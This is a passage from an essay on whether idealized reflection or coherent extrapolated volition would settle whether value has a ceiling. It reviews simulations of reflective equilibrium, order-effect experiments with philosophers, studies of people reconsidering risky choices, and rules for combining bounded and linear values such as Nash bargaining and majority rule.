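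In practice the model usually reaches a global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95% of the fixed points were global optima. When they used four chosen starting points and varied the weights at random 500 times, 88% of the fixed points were.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of conditions. Two versions search all the possible theories, or all the possible sets of commitments, at each step. The other two search only nearby alternatives, so that a person revises their commitments about one sentence at a time. Each kind of search comes with either squared penalties, as in the original, or plain ones. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* gives the results:

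| Search | Penalties | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Squared | 76% | 49% |
| Wide | Plain | 73% | 33% |
| Nearby | Squared | 33% | 27% |
| Nearby | Plain | 45% | 14% |

Searching nearby alternatives is closer to how people revise their views, and it is the only practical method when there are many sentences. But it is much less likely to find the best combination, and its success rate falls as the number of sentences grows.

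An idealized reasoner with unlimited time could search every combination and never get stuck at a local optimum. But more searching wouldn't help it choose between combinations that tied for the highest score. In *General Ensemble Properties*, 58% of the set-ups had more than one global optimum, and the average number of global optima was about five. Ties were especially common in the versions with plain penalties when account and faithfulness had equal weight. At one such setting, the average was 32 global optima, and the wide-search process reached only about eight fixed points.

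The weights also affect the kind of answer reflection reaches. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* reports that, with plain penalties, if faithfulness has even slightly more weight than account, every global optimum keeps all the initial commitments it can. If account has slightly more weight, the commitments in every global optimum match the theory's implications exactly. A tiny difference in weights might therefore determine whether someone with conflicting intuitions about long shots keeps the conflict or resolves it. Freivogel and Cacean found that results varied so much with settings like these that they drew no general conclusion about how well the model variants perform.

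### Simulated rates of convergence

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the original model to test how often reflection gives a single answer. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each with seven sentences, and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments. He reasoned that critics can't fairly blame the method for the results of an incomplete search, so he counted only the best outcomes, in which the process reached a global optimum and the theory implied exactly what the person accepted.

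Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such outcome, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to exactly one. The other 23% could reach different endpoints from the same initial commitments, with the same arguments and weights. Different endpoints can still agree on some sentences, so the answer to a particular question, such as whether value has a ceiling, might differ between endpoints in fewer than 23% of cases.

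People with different starting points agreed much less. In 2,444 of the networks, each set of initial commitments led to exactly one outcome, but the two outcomes were the same in only 648 of these (27%). Reflection still brought people closer together. Freivogel found that only 7% of the pairs of initial commitments could be combined without contradiction, while 31% of the pairs of endpoints could. He attributes much of this to systematicity, because it leaves fewer theories worth considering. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found that even when every individual reached an equilibrium, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

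Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments in each of 30 networks. The successful sets in a network typically led to only 22 different endpoints, which counts against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. But in every network, each sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in at least one other. If one of those sentences had been "value has a ceiling", some starting points would have led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

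These rates could be too optimistic for real reflection. Freivogel notes that a realistic application can involve more than a hundred sentences, which allows over 10^47 sets of commitments and far more opportunities for ties. On the other hand, people in the model never talk to each other. Freivogel suggests that people who find they have reached very different views should treat the disagreement as a reason to keep revising.

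### The same judgements in two batches

None of these simulations tests the order of arguments directly. Every sentence and argument is present from the beginning, which matches the advice to hear everything first. In the version Freivogel used, random choices between tied options are the only source of path dependence. His 77% is therefore the share of successful starting points that lead to a single outcome when the order of arguments cannot affect the result.

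A small change to the seven-sentence example shows what could happen if it did. Suppose the person considers the same five judgements in two batches and reaches an equilibrium in between. If they consider sentences 3, 4 and 5 first, then in the model they adopt sentence 1, that value is linear, along with the negation of sentence 6. They then consider sentences 6 and 7 and find both convincing, so they accept 6 in place of its negation. From then on, faithfulness measures how well they keep to this updated set of commitments.

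When they run the process again with the same weights, they reverse sentence 6 and drop sentence 7, which leaves sentence 1 as their only principle. The theory they formed from the first batch now fits most of what they believe, so the two new judgements look like the exceptions.

The example is symmetrical, so a person who considers sentences 5, 6 and 7 first, then 3 and 4, ends up believing in a ceiling. Neither result involves a random choice. As in the toy model, the order matters because the person settles on a view before considering all the judgements, although this time they are willing to accept new judgements that contradict it. They could undo the effect by going back to the five original judgements and weighing them all at once, but that would return them to the tie, where a coin toss decides whether they believe in a ceiling.

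## What happens when real people reconsider their judgements?

A model can show how the order of arguments might determine where reflection ends, but not whether this happens in people. The closest experiments on order use two cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man to his death in its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but condemn pushing the man.

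Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. The figure rose from 55% to 71% for the other academics and from 53% to 68% for the non-academics, so training in philosophy did not visibly reduce the effect of order.

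People's judgements about Push are firmer than their judgements about the switch, and the influence runs mostly from the first to the second. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man tends to judge flipping the switch more harshly, whereas someone who has just approved of flipping the switch usually still condemns the push.

### Principles chosen afterwards

At the end of the experiment, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse, since the man's body stops the boxcar, while the death on the side track does nothing to help the five.

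In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. The experiment also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to distinguish between the cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine. When both came in the opposite order, 28% did. Order affected ethics specialists with PhDs nearly as much, with 62% and 29% endorsing the doctrine.

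All the philosophers had read the same cases before they answered, and only the order differed. This is therefore path dependence in the strict sense, and it affected their judgements about a general principle that most of them already knew.

Schwitzgebel interprets philosophical skill in such cases as largely skill at finding principles to justify judgements one has already made. The commenter Jeremy Pierce objected that looking for the principle behind our judgements may be how moral theory should proceed. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way could still be true, but that such large shifts suggest most philosophers were not applying it consistently. Who is right hardly matters for extrapolated volition, because even if the method is sound, people who have read all the same cases can still end up with different principles if their starting judgements depend on the order in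 which they read them.

However, a larger experiment in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) did not reproduce the effect on principles. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. The experiment differed from the original in several ways, and the version most like the original included only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research. Among them the rates were 55% and 54%, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference as large as the original 16 points. The effect of order on judgements about cases is therefore much better supported than its effect on principles.

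In the 2015 experiment, the choice of examples did affect answers about one principle. Instead of Push, some participants saw a case called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Afterwards, 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming one person to help several is morally better when done face to face than when done impersonally. Only 22% of those who had seen Push agreed.

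### Being asked to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection helps, using the larger sample of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

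On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of people who gave Push and Switch the same rating rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second.

Asking people to reflect changed their answers. Of those asked, 39% rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order, even though the sample was large enough that a fairly small reduction would probably have shown up.

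Some philosophers had hoped that expert judgements would be more stable than ordinary people's, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no support for it. Order effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases well, claimed expertise on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among ethics specialists, the share rating the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56%, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

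In another part of the experiment, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 for certain, while programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die.

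Someone who values each life saved equally should be indifferent between the programmes. A value function that levels off favours A, and a preference for B suggests that each further life saved counts for more than the last. So the wording determined whether most philosophers seemed to value each further life less or more than the one before. Because the programmes are exactly tied if every life counts equally, a slight influence could have swayed anyone close to that view.

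The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers might be rational, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers to both cases equally. But people's second answers moved towards what the opposite wording would have produced, as if anchored by the first case.

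A stronger objection is that a minute or two is very little reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the results, and remain inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much. Another commenter on the 2012 results, Aaron Maltais, suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them answer again. Schwitzgebel did not know whether the warning would help or would strengthen the desire to be consistent, which he thinks partly causes the effect. He added that even if the answers became stable, they might be wrong.

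The order in which people meet cases might also affect the views of a whole profession. The philosopher Mike Otsuka described a case in which the side track loops back, so that the diverted trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Philosophers widely think that diverting it is permissible, but they first met this case alongside the ordinary Switch case. Otsuka showed students a case like Push first, followed by a looping version, and most of those who gave an opinion thought that killing the one was wrong in both. This was only a show of hands in one lecture course. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

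### Second thoughts about investments

The experiments with boxcars test whether judgements are stable, but not whether people's values become more or less linear when they correct their mistakes. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) comes closer to testing that. It uses a short procedure to approximate what risks people would take under ideal conditions, with full deliberation and no errors of thought.

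The researchers gave 596 students at Cornell University hypothetical choices between retirement investments, and 237 of the students returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students first made the same choices several times, with the investments described in different ways. The researchers then showed them pairs of their conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. A student could change either choice, both or neither.

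One choice was between a guaranteed $150,000 a year and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. The gamble pays $166,500 on average, so a person who valued money linearly would take it. Economists often describe people who refuse such gambles with a family of value functions that have *constant relative risk aversion*. The strength of the aversion is a number γ (gamma), which is 0 for linear value and 1 for logarithmic value. If γ is above 1 and a person currently has *m* to spend each year, the value of having *c* instead can be written as

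V(c) = 1 − (m/c)^(γ−1).

This function has a ceiling of 1. If γ is 3, doubling a person's spending takes them three quarters of the way to the ceiling, and multiplying it by ten takes them 99% of the way. Someone with a γ of about 1.6 would be indifferent between the two investments above, and anyone with a higher γ would take the guaranteed income. In an earlier survey of older Americans, the 10th and 90th percentiles of γ were about 2.5 and 16.

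The survey asked only about ordinary incomes, so these figures don't establish whether most people put a ceiling on the value of money. Taken literally, they would mean that most people do, but a function with no ceiling could fit the same answers.

Reconsideration removed much of the inconsistency in the choices of students who came to both sessions. They made 22.4% of the possible inconsistent choices at the start and 8.4% by the end. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that random variation in choices fell by 70%, but they found no evidence of a systematic change in risk aversion.

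If the curve in people's value functions came mostly from confusion, clearing up the confusion should have made the functions straighter. This is the closest evidence on whether reflection does that, and it gives no sign that it does. The evidence is weak because the estimates of average risk aversion were noisy, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. The procedure also looked for conflicts between choices, and a person's choices can be consistent at any value of γ. For example, a student who always preferred the safe investment would have had no inconsistency to correct.

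Valuing money also differs from valuing lives. Someone may care less about their second $100,000 because the first bought what they most needed, but still think a second happy life matters as much as the first. So even a clear result about money would not show whether reflection makes concern for other people more linear.

Students might have revised their choices just because a researcher asked about them. To check, the researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so being asked does not by itself explain most of the revisions. But students may still have taken the question as a hint that consistency was the right answer.

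One inconsistency did not decline. Some choices appeared alone, and others appeared next to greyed-out outcomes that could have happened earlier but had not. Expected utility theory treats those outcomes as irrelevant, but they still affected some students' choices after several chances to reconsider. This loosely resembles the dispute over ancient Egypt, although that dispute concerns the lives of distant people, while the greyed-out outcomes were ones the students themselves could have had.

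Benjamin and colleagues accept that moving partway towards ideal conditions might not bring choices closer to the ideal ones. They found no sign that students moved one way and then back within a session, which is encouraging, but they could not observe the choices that full deliberation would produce.

### Keep the axiom or keep the choice?

People who notice a conflict between a principle and a choice can give up either one. The best-known case concerns Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice imply a ceiling on value. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him a pair of problems. In a standard version, a person draws one of 100 tickets, and each option pays the following amounts in millions of dollars:

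| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, riskier | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, and the two choices are identical if we ignore those tickets.

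No value function, bounded or unbounded, produces this pattern. If winning nothing is worth 0, preferring the safer option in the first choice requires 0.11 × V(1) to be greater than 0.10 × V(5), and preferring the riskier option in the second requires 0.11 × V(1) to be smaller. Someone who keeps both preferences on reflection does not rank gambles by expected value, so they can turn down long shots without having bounded values.

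Savage made the choices his own theory forbids, then decided that he had made an error and changed them. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine the structure of the reasoning that led him to change them. But Savage had written the theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what other people would do.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* They asked 29 people to make choices of this kind, then showed those who had broken the axiom Savage's argument for following it, and those who had followed it Allais's argument for breaking it. When people chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test, including both arguments, with 147 people who could win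 real money.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first had people choose which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Most (83%) chose the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of those people then broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, or do nothing.

| Experiment | People facing a conflict | Sided with the axiom | Sided against it |
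|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | Chose the axiom, then broke it | 34% changed their choices | 16% dropped the axiom |
| Osnabrück, Savage's argument | Had broken the axiom | 53% changed to follow it | 47% broke it again |
| Osnabrück, Allais's argument | Had followed the axiom | 62% followed it again | 38% changed to break it |

In every row, people were more likely to revise in favor of the axiom than against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most violations were mistakes, though half of the people in the first row neither changed their choices to fit the axiom nor dropped it. In Osnabrück, overall support for the axiom did not rise. Savage's argument for it persuaded 32 people and Allais's argument against it persuaded 33, because more people had started out following the axiom and so heard Allais's argument.

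Before the Osnabrück participants were given the arguments, those who broke the axiom did so in Allais's direction about as often as in the opposite direction, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 broke it in Allais's direction and 11 in the other. Reflection removed many of the violations that nobody defends and increased the number that have an argument in their favour. Both sides of the dispute over a ceiling have serious arguments, so on this evidence a brief exposure to them might make people's views more orderly without making them agree.

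After one argument, 65 of the 147 people (44%) switched to or from the axiom. Some of them would probably have switched anyway, since people often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched as often as those who read only the one against their choice, so hearing only one side does not seem to explain the result.

### From boxcars to galaxies

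None of these experiments varied the order of arguments about very large populations or tiny probabilities. The largest group at risk was 800 people. The Cornell students never faced a probability below 25%, and the Osnabrück lotteries could not include one below 1%. The Osnabrück participants earned about €13 on average, and even the Cornell students who returned spent only a few hours on the task. A person deciding how much value the universe can contain would need to consider much stranger cases and spend more time on them.

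Considering Push affects people's judgements about Switch more than the reverse, and the mugger and the devil's trades might show a similar asymmetry. Suppose people refuse to pay Pascal's mugger as firmly as they hold their judgement about Push, but their acceptance of the devil's trades shifts as easily as their judgement about Switch. People who met the mugger first might then become suspicious of the trades and settle on bounded values. Those who met the trades first might accept them, still refuse the mugger, and have to reconcile the two judgements. In that case, changing the order would not simply turn bounded values into linear ones. If the judgement about the trades were firmer, meeting them first might instead make people more willing to pay the mugger.

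## Does the answer depend on who reflects?

Two people could each reflect perfectly, reach a settled view, and still disagree about whether value has a ceiling. The disagreement would hardly show at present, because people with bounded values and people with linear values both want to cure diseases and end extreme poverty, and neither faces choices large enough to reveal the difference. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this kind of agreement is weak evidence of where people would end up after long reflection.

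### Ten metres and a hundred miles

Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can pursue them together until everyone has plenty. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

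Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out how little people have reflected so far. They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views, with everyone still close to the start. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot, in any direction, must still be near each other, but if they walk 100 miles in directions one degree apart, they end up about 1.7 miles apart. *To first order, moral realism and moral anti-realism are the same thing* describes a similar walk, in which someone keeps revising a morality until it meets formal criteria such as consistency. Nobody knows in advance how long that will take, so the result may be very far from the starting point.

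People's values can drift apart while everyone still agrees on whether value has a ceiling. In a toy model, everyone starts on the bounded side, 10 units from the boundary between bounded and unbounded value, and each step of reflection moves each person a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 unit. In the last column, the arguments also pull each person 0.1 units per step towards unbounded value.

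| Steps of reflection | Believe in a ceiling, no pull | Believe in a ceiling, slight pull against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 98% | 93% |
| 100 | 84% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 54% | Almost 0% |

The original consensus disappears in both columns. Without a pull, it becomes a nearly even split, and with one, a new consensus forms on the other side. Random scatter grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a steady pull grows in direct proportion, so even a weak pull outweighs the scatter if people reflect for long enough. The disagreement about convergence is therefore mostly about whether the arguments pull everyone the same way at all.

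### What might pull people together

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several reasons to expect such a pull. Many moral disputes may rest on facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes may rest on reasoning mistakes that people would admit if shown them. They also quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy moves slowly because human brains are badly suited to it, which he illustrates by comparing our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Far more capable advisers could correct the factual errors and bad reasoning, and run billions of trial reflections for each person from different starting points.

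They reply that people can diverge without making mistakes, because they start with different intuitions and endorse different ways of reflecting. If there were one objectively correct way to idealize values, everyone could use it, but accepting it would remove the usual motive for subjectivism, which is suspicion of objective moral standards. If each person's own preferences determine the procedure, people can choose different ones, for instance by setting different limits on how far their views may change.

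Even if people agreed that value has an upper bound, they could still disagree about how high it is and how value rises toward it. Someone whose values level off at one flourishing solar system would disagree with someone whose values level off at a billion galaxies about most of the large choices humanity might face.

Some people would also want to limit their reflection so that it could never overturn their religion or their special concern for biological humans. Extrapolated volition depends partly on how people want to reflect, so a designer would have to either respect these limits or overrule them.

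Philosophers who connect value with idealized attitudes also disagree about convergence. According to the working notes *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Michael Smith thinks we can have some confidence that fully rational people would come to want the same things, David Lewis leaves the matter open, and David Sobel thinks it unlikely. Smith also appeals to history, since moral views seem to have moved closer together on slavery and other issues. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues, however, that such movement can have causes other than reasoned debate. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if the other side had won the Second World War or the Cold War.

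A more radical objection is that a single person has no fixed values to extrapolate. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to prove a theorem, and argues that one person could have become either, depending on upbringing. A commenter replied that depending on circumstances makes values harder to work out but not arbitrary, since a person could have a general rule for what to want in each situation. That seems right about hunting and mathematics, but it helps less if the same person would always want more after growing up in scarcity and would come to be satisfied with a limited amount after growing up in plenty. A decision about the whole universe can follow only one of these preferences or a compromise between them, so the rule would have to specify which upbringing counts.

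### What specialists agree on

Philosophers have reflected on such questions more than most people, and they remain divided. In a large survey in 2020, 37% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology (which centres on duties and rights) and 31% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes). Some chose more than one. On immortality, 45% said they would choose it and 41% said they would not. This question is one of the closest to the dispute about a ceiling, though a person might refuse immortality for fear of boredom and still think that the billionth happy life matters as much as the first. Among philosophers who had also taken part in 2009, the balance between most rival positions had shifted by less than two percentage points. Individual changes could have cancelled out, but there is little sign that another decade of thought brought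 these philosophers closer to agreement.

The survey had no question about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 specialists in that field agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The signatories neither accept nor reject the conclusion itself. They include Beckstead, Tarsney, Ng and MacAskill, who hold or defend quite different views, and they reached the agreement for different reasons.

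Accepting or rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion would not settle whether value has a ceiling. Someone who ranks populations by total happiness must accept the conclusion whether or not the value of that total has a ceiling, because the ceiling affects only choices between gambles. Ng's proposal, which starts from average welfare, has a different kind of limit and avoids the conclusion.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 laypeople, who generally thought it good to create a new happy person. The view that adding happy people is neutral therefore does not describe common opinion, but someone could think each addition is good and still think it matters less than the last.

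### Seventy per cent satiable, thirty per cent linear

Suppose that after reflection, 70% of people have satiable values, which reach 99% of their maximum with 1% of all resources, and 30% have linear values. Whether the group's combined values are satiable depends on the rule used to combine them, as it does when one person's many ideal selves disagree.

One rule is bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a deal in which a majority with fairly ordinary hopes turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, takes every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want.

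The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, makes this precise. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, compared with what they would get if they failed to agree. Suppose that failure leaves everyone with nothing, and that each group's influence reflects its numbers. The solution then maximises

S^0.7 × L^0.3,

where S is the satiable group's value as a fraction of its maximum and L is the share of resources that the linear group directs. If the satiable group's values follow the bounded function 1 − e^(−x/k), it receives 1.5% of the resources and gets 99.9% of its maximum value. The linear group directs the other 98.5%. If the total doubled, nearly all of the increase would go to the linear group too, so the whole group would behave as if it were insatiable even though most of its members are not.

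Under this rule, the outcome can depend much more on the shape of the satiable group's curve than on headcount. The table compares two curves that both reach 99% of their maximum with 1% of the resources.

| People with linear values | Resources they direct if the curve is 1 − e^(−x/k) | Resources they direct if the curve is x/(x + k) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
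| One in a million | 95.7% | 1.0% |

The curve x/(x + k) approaches its ceiling more slowly, so people with such values still care a little about the last few per cent. If there are enough of them, they outbid a single person whose values are linear. Two groups that both seem easily satisfied can therefore bargain very differently.

The outcome also depends on what happens if the groups fail to agree. If each group then keeps resources in proportion to its numbers, the satiable group already has 70%, which is as good as everything by its standards. It would lose almost nothing by giving most of this away, but it has no reason to unless it gets something in return.

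In his own summary of the essay, Will MacAskill mentions different attitudes to risk as one basis for trade, and these could be the missing reason. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an accident will destroy everything the satiable group owns. With the bounded function, the group would give up as many as 69 of its 70 percentage points of resources to anyone who could guarantee that it would keep the last one. The linear group would gladly sell that insurance.

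Linear groups gain much less from bargaining with one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each make a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, even though they seem to have more in common, because no act of worship serves both gods. If the linear 30% consisted of ten equal groups like these, each would direct a little under a tenth of the resources, and each would think the future fell far short of the best it could be.

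The date of the bargain can also change the result. Many people may have some wants that are quickly met and others that grow in proportion to their resources. While they are poor, a deal that meets the first kind gives them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, only the second kind is left unmet, and they bargain like people who have only that kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that parties can make threats. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, might threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. A designer of extrapolated volition would have to decide whether the imagined bargainers may make such threats.

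Majority rule leads to the opposite answer. The satiable 70% decide, and with the bounded function they would direct all the resources, even though raising their share from 1.5% to 100% increases their value by less than a tenth of a per cent. The linear group gets nothing, and the group's combined values are bounded, since doubling its resources would make almost no difference to the people in charge. A generous majority might leave the surplus to the minority, but a disapproving one might ban what the minority wants most. MacAskill compares such a ban to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning some of the best goods money can buy.

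Yudkowsky's proposal follows neither rule, since its result also depends on how strong and how clear each preference is. The satiable group's preference about the last 98% of resources is very weak, but it could still be clear.

### A gamble with everything

Bargaining works well here because the groups can divide the resources. Suppose they are instead offered a gamble with a 50% chance of tripling all resources and a 50% chance of losing everything.

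If the two groups could divide the gamble, the linear group would stake its 98.5%, the satiable group would keep its 1.5% safe, and both would be content. If everyone must take the gamble or nobody can, the linear group wants to accept because the gamble raises expected resources by half, but the satiable group wants to refuse because its expected value would fall from 0.999 to about 0.5.

No transfer of resources between the groups can resolve this conflict. Even if the linear group promised all the winnings to the satiable group, the satiable group's expected value would still be about 0.5, because nothing would remain to compensate it after a loss. The satiable group could offer its 1.5% to the linear group for refusing the gamble, but the linear group would then have only 100% of the present resources, compared with an expected 148% or so if it gambled. The same conflict arises whenever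 the chance of tripling is between one third and about 99.9%.

Under majority rule, the group refuses the gamble. It also refuses under the Nash solution, because accepting would lower the best available product from 0.99 to 0.69. So the same group, using the same rule, can spend its resources as if its values were linear and turn down risks as if they were bounded. There may be no single value function that describes what such a group wants.

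### Combine first or extrapolate first?

So far each person has reflected alone before anyone combined the results. Stuart Armstrong questions this order in his post *CEV* (short for coherent extrapolated volition). He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are polite or kind from day to day, a better guide to how they vote and give to charity, and a better one still to how they would redesign the universe, where one person's ideal may be terrible to another. Extrapolation moves people from everyday questions towards these distant ones, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". Armstrong, who does not support the proposal, thinks it would be better to combine people's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result.

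The order of reflection could reverse the answer about whether values are bounded. Suppose each person feels drawn to two intuitions, and reflection turns the stronger one into a settled view.

| | Long shots are a mistake | More is always better | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 70% | 6 | 5 | Bounded |
| Each of the 30% | 2 | 10 | Unbounded |
| Average of everyone | 4.8 | 6.5 | Unbounded |

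If people reflect first and then vote, bounded values win 70 to 30. If someone averages their intuitions first and then extrapolates the average, the result is unbounded values, which 70% of the people would reject after reflecting. Averaging also requires a common scale for the strength of different people's intuitions, which Armstrong's post does not provide.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that extrapolation should replace a person's abstract ideology with accurate expectations of what would happen. The procedure would work out what the fundamentalist would choose if he anticipated the same events as the machine, rather than having the machine tell him that God does not exist. This should remove most abstract thinking, except where it applies to situations that people would live through. When asked whether this had always been the plan, Yudkowsky said that he hadn't explicitly formulated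 the issue earlier and was still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges. The remedy may be least useful for deciding whether values have a ceiling, because people can imagine living in a flourishing solar system but would not experience the difference between ten billion such systems and twenty billion.

Another commenter thought extrapolation would make agreement easier. They argued that people have become more cooperative over time, and that if this continued, wiser people would settle on a joint set of aims even if their ultimate values differed. The commenter was hoping for a good bargain between people who still disagree, so the result would depend on the bargaining rule.

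### Whom to count

A third commenter on the post suggested extrapolating the values of each human community separately, or even those of each group of living things in proportion to its moral weight. The reply was that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people later learned something that would make them want to escape it. Separate communities would suit the satiable group, which needs little, but they could not settle whether to take a gamble that can't be divided among them.

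The choice of whom to include matters differently under different rules. Under majority rule, adding or removing a few people changes the answer only if the two sides are nearly equal. Under bargaining with the bounded function, the group behaves almost the same whether 30% or 1% of its members have linear values, but excluding the last 1% would leave nobody to direct the resources that the others barely want.

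Any rule that gives each individual equal weight also favors groups that can multiply. The same commenter later drafted a scheme in which perfect copies of a being add no moral weight until their experiences differ, so that no movement could take over the universe by outbreeding everyone else. Slower changes in numbers and wealth would be harder to exclude. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about the distant future may save more and have more children. If such people tend to have linear values, a count taken in a thousand years would give those values more weight than a count taken today.

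## Is extrapolated volition still a well-defined target?

Suppose we run an idealization procedure many times from the same starting point, and some runs end with bounded values while others end with linear ones. Someone who meant to act on the result could accept whichever answer turns up, wait, act only where the two answers agree, average them, or pick one. These are sensible ways to handle some disagreements, but a disagreement about whether value is bounded is an unusually hard case for them.

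### Any nice place will do

Yudkowsky expected that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final versions, each acceptable by its own standards. He suggested that the process could check whether wise philosophers would think one of them clearly best. If several remained, each best by its own criterion, his reaction was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in what he called a Nice Place to Live, which he pictured as a world with a few background rules that anyone could learn, where people were free to run their own lives. He also thought accidents would inevitably shape the future, since even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect what they wrote.

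Accepting any endpoint that is nice enough makes sense if the endpoints are all about equally good. But "nice enough" is a threshold, and linear values have no natural threshold. Almost anyone would find a flourishing solar system a nice place to live, but only someone whose values have a low ceiling would think it was nearly as good as the future could be. Accepting any nice endpoint therefore favors low-ceiling values in practice.

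Yudkowsky also considered having a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was uneasy about giving the past a veto over the future, because people from 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 horrifying. A Last Judge could still stop a catastrophe that people would condemn however their values were extrapolated. But in deciding whether to risk a flourishing civilisation for a small chance of a vastly larger one, the judge would have to rely on their own view of whether value is bounded.

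### What waiting costs

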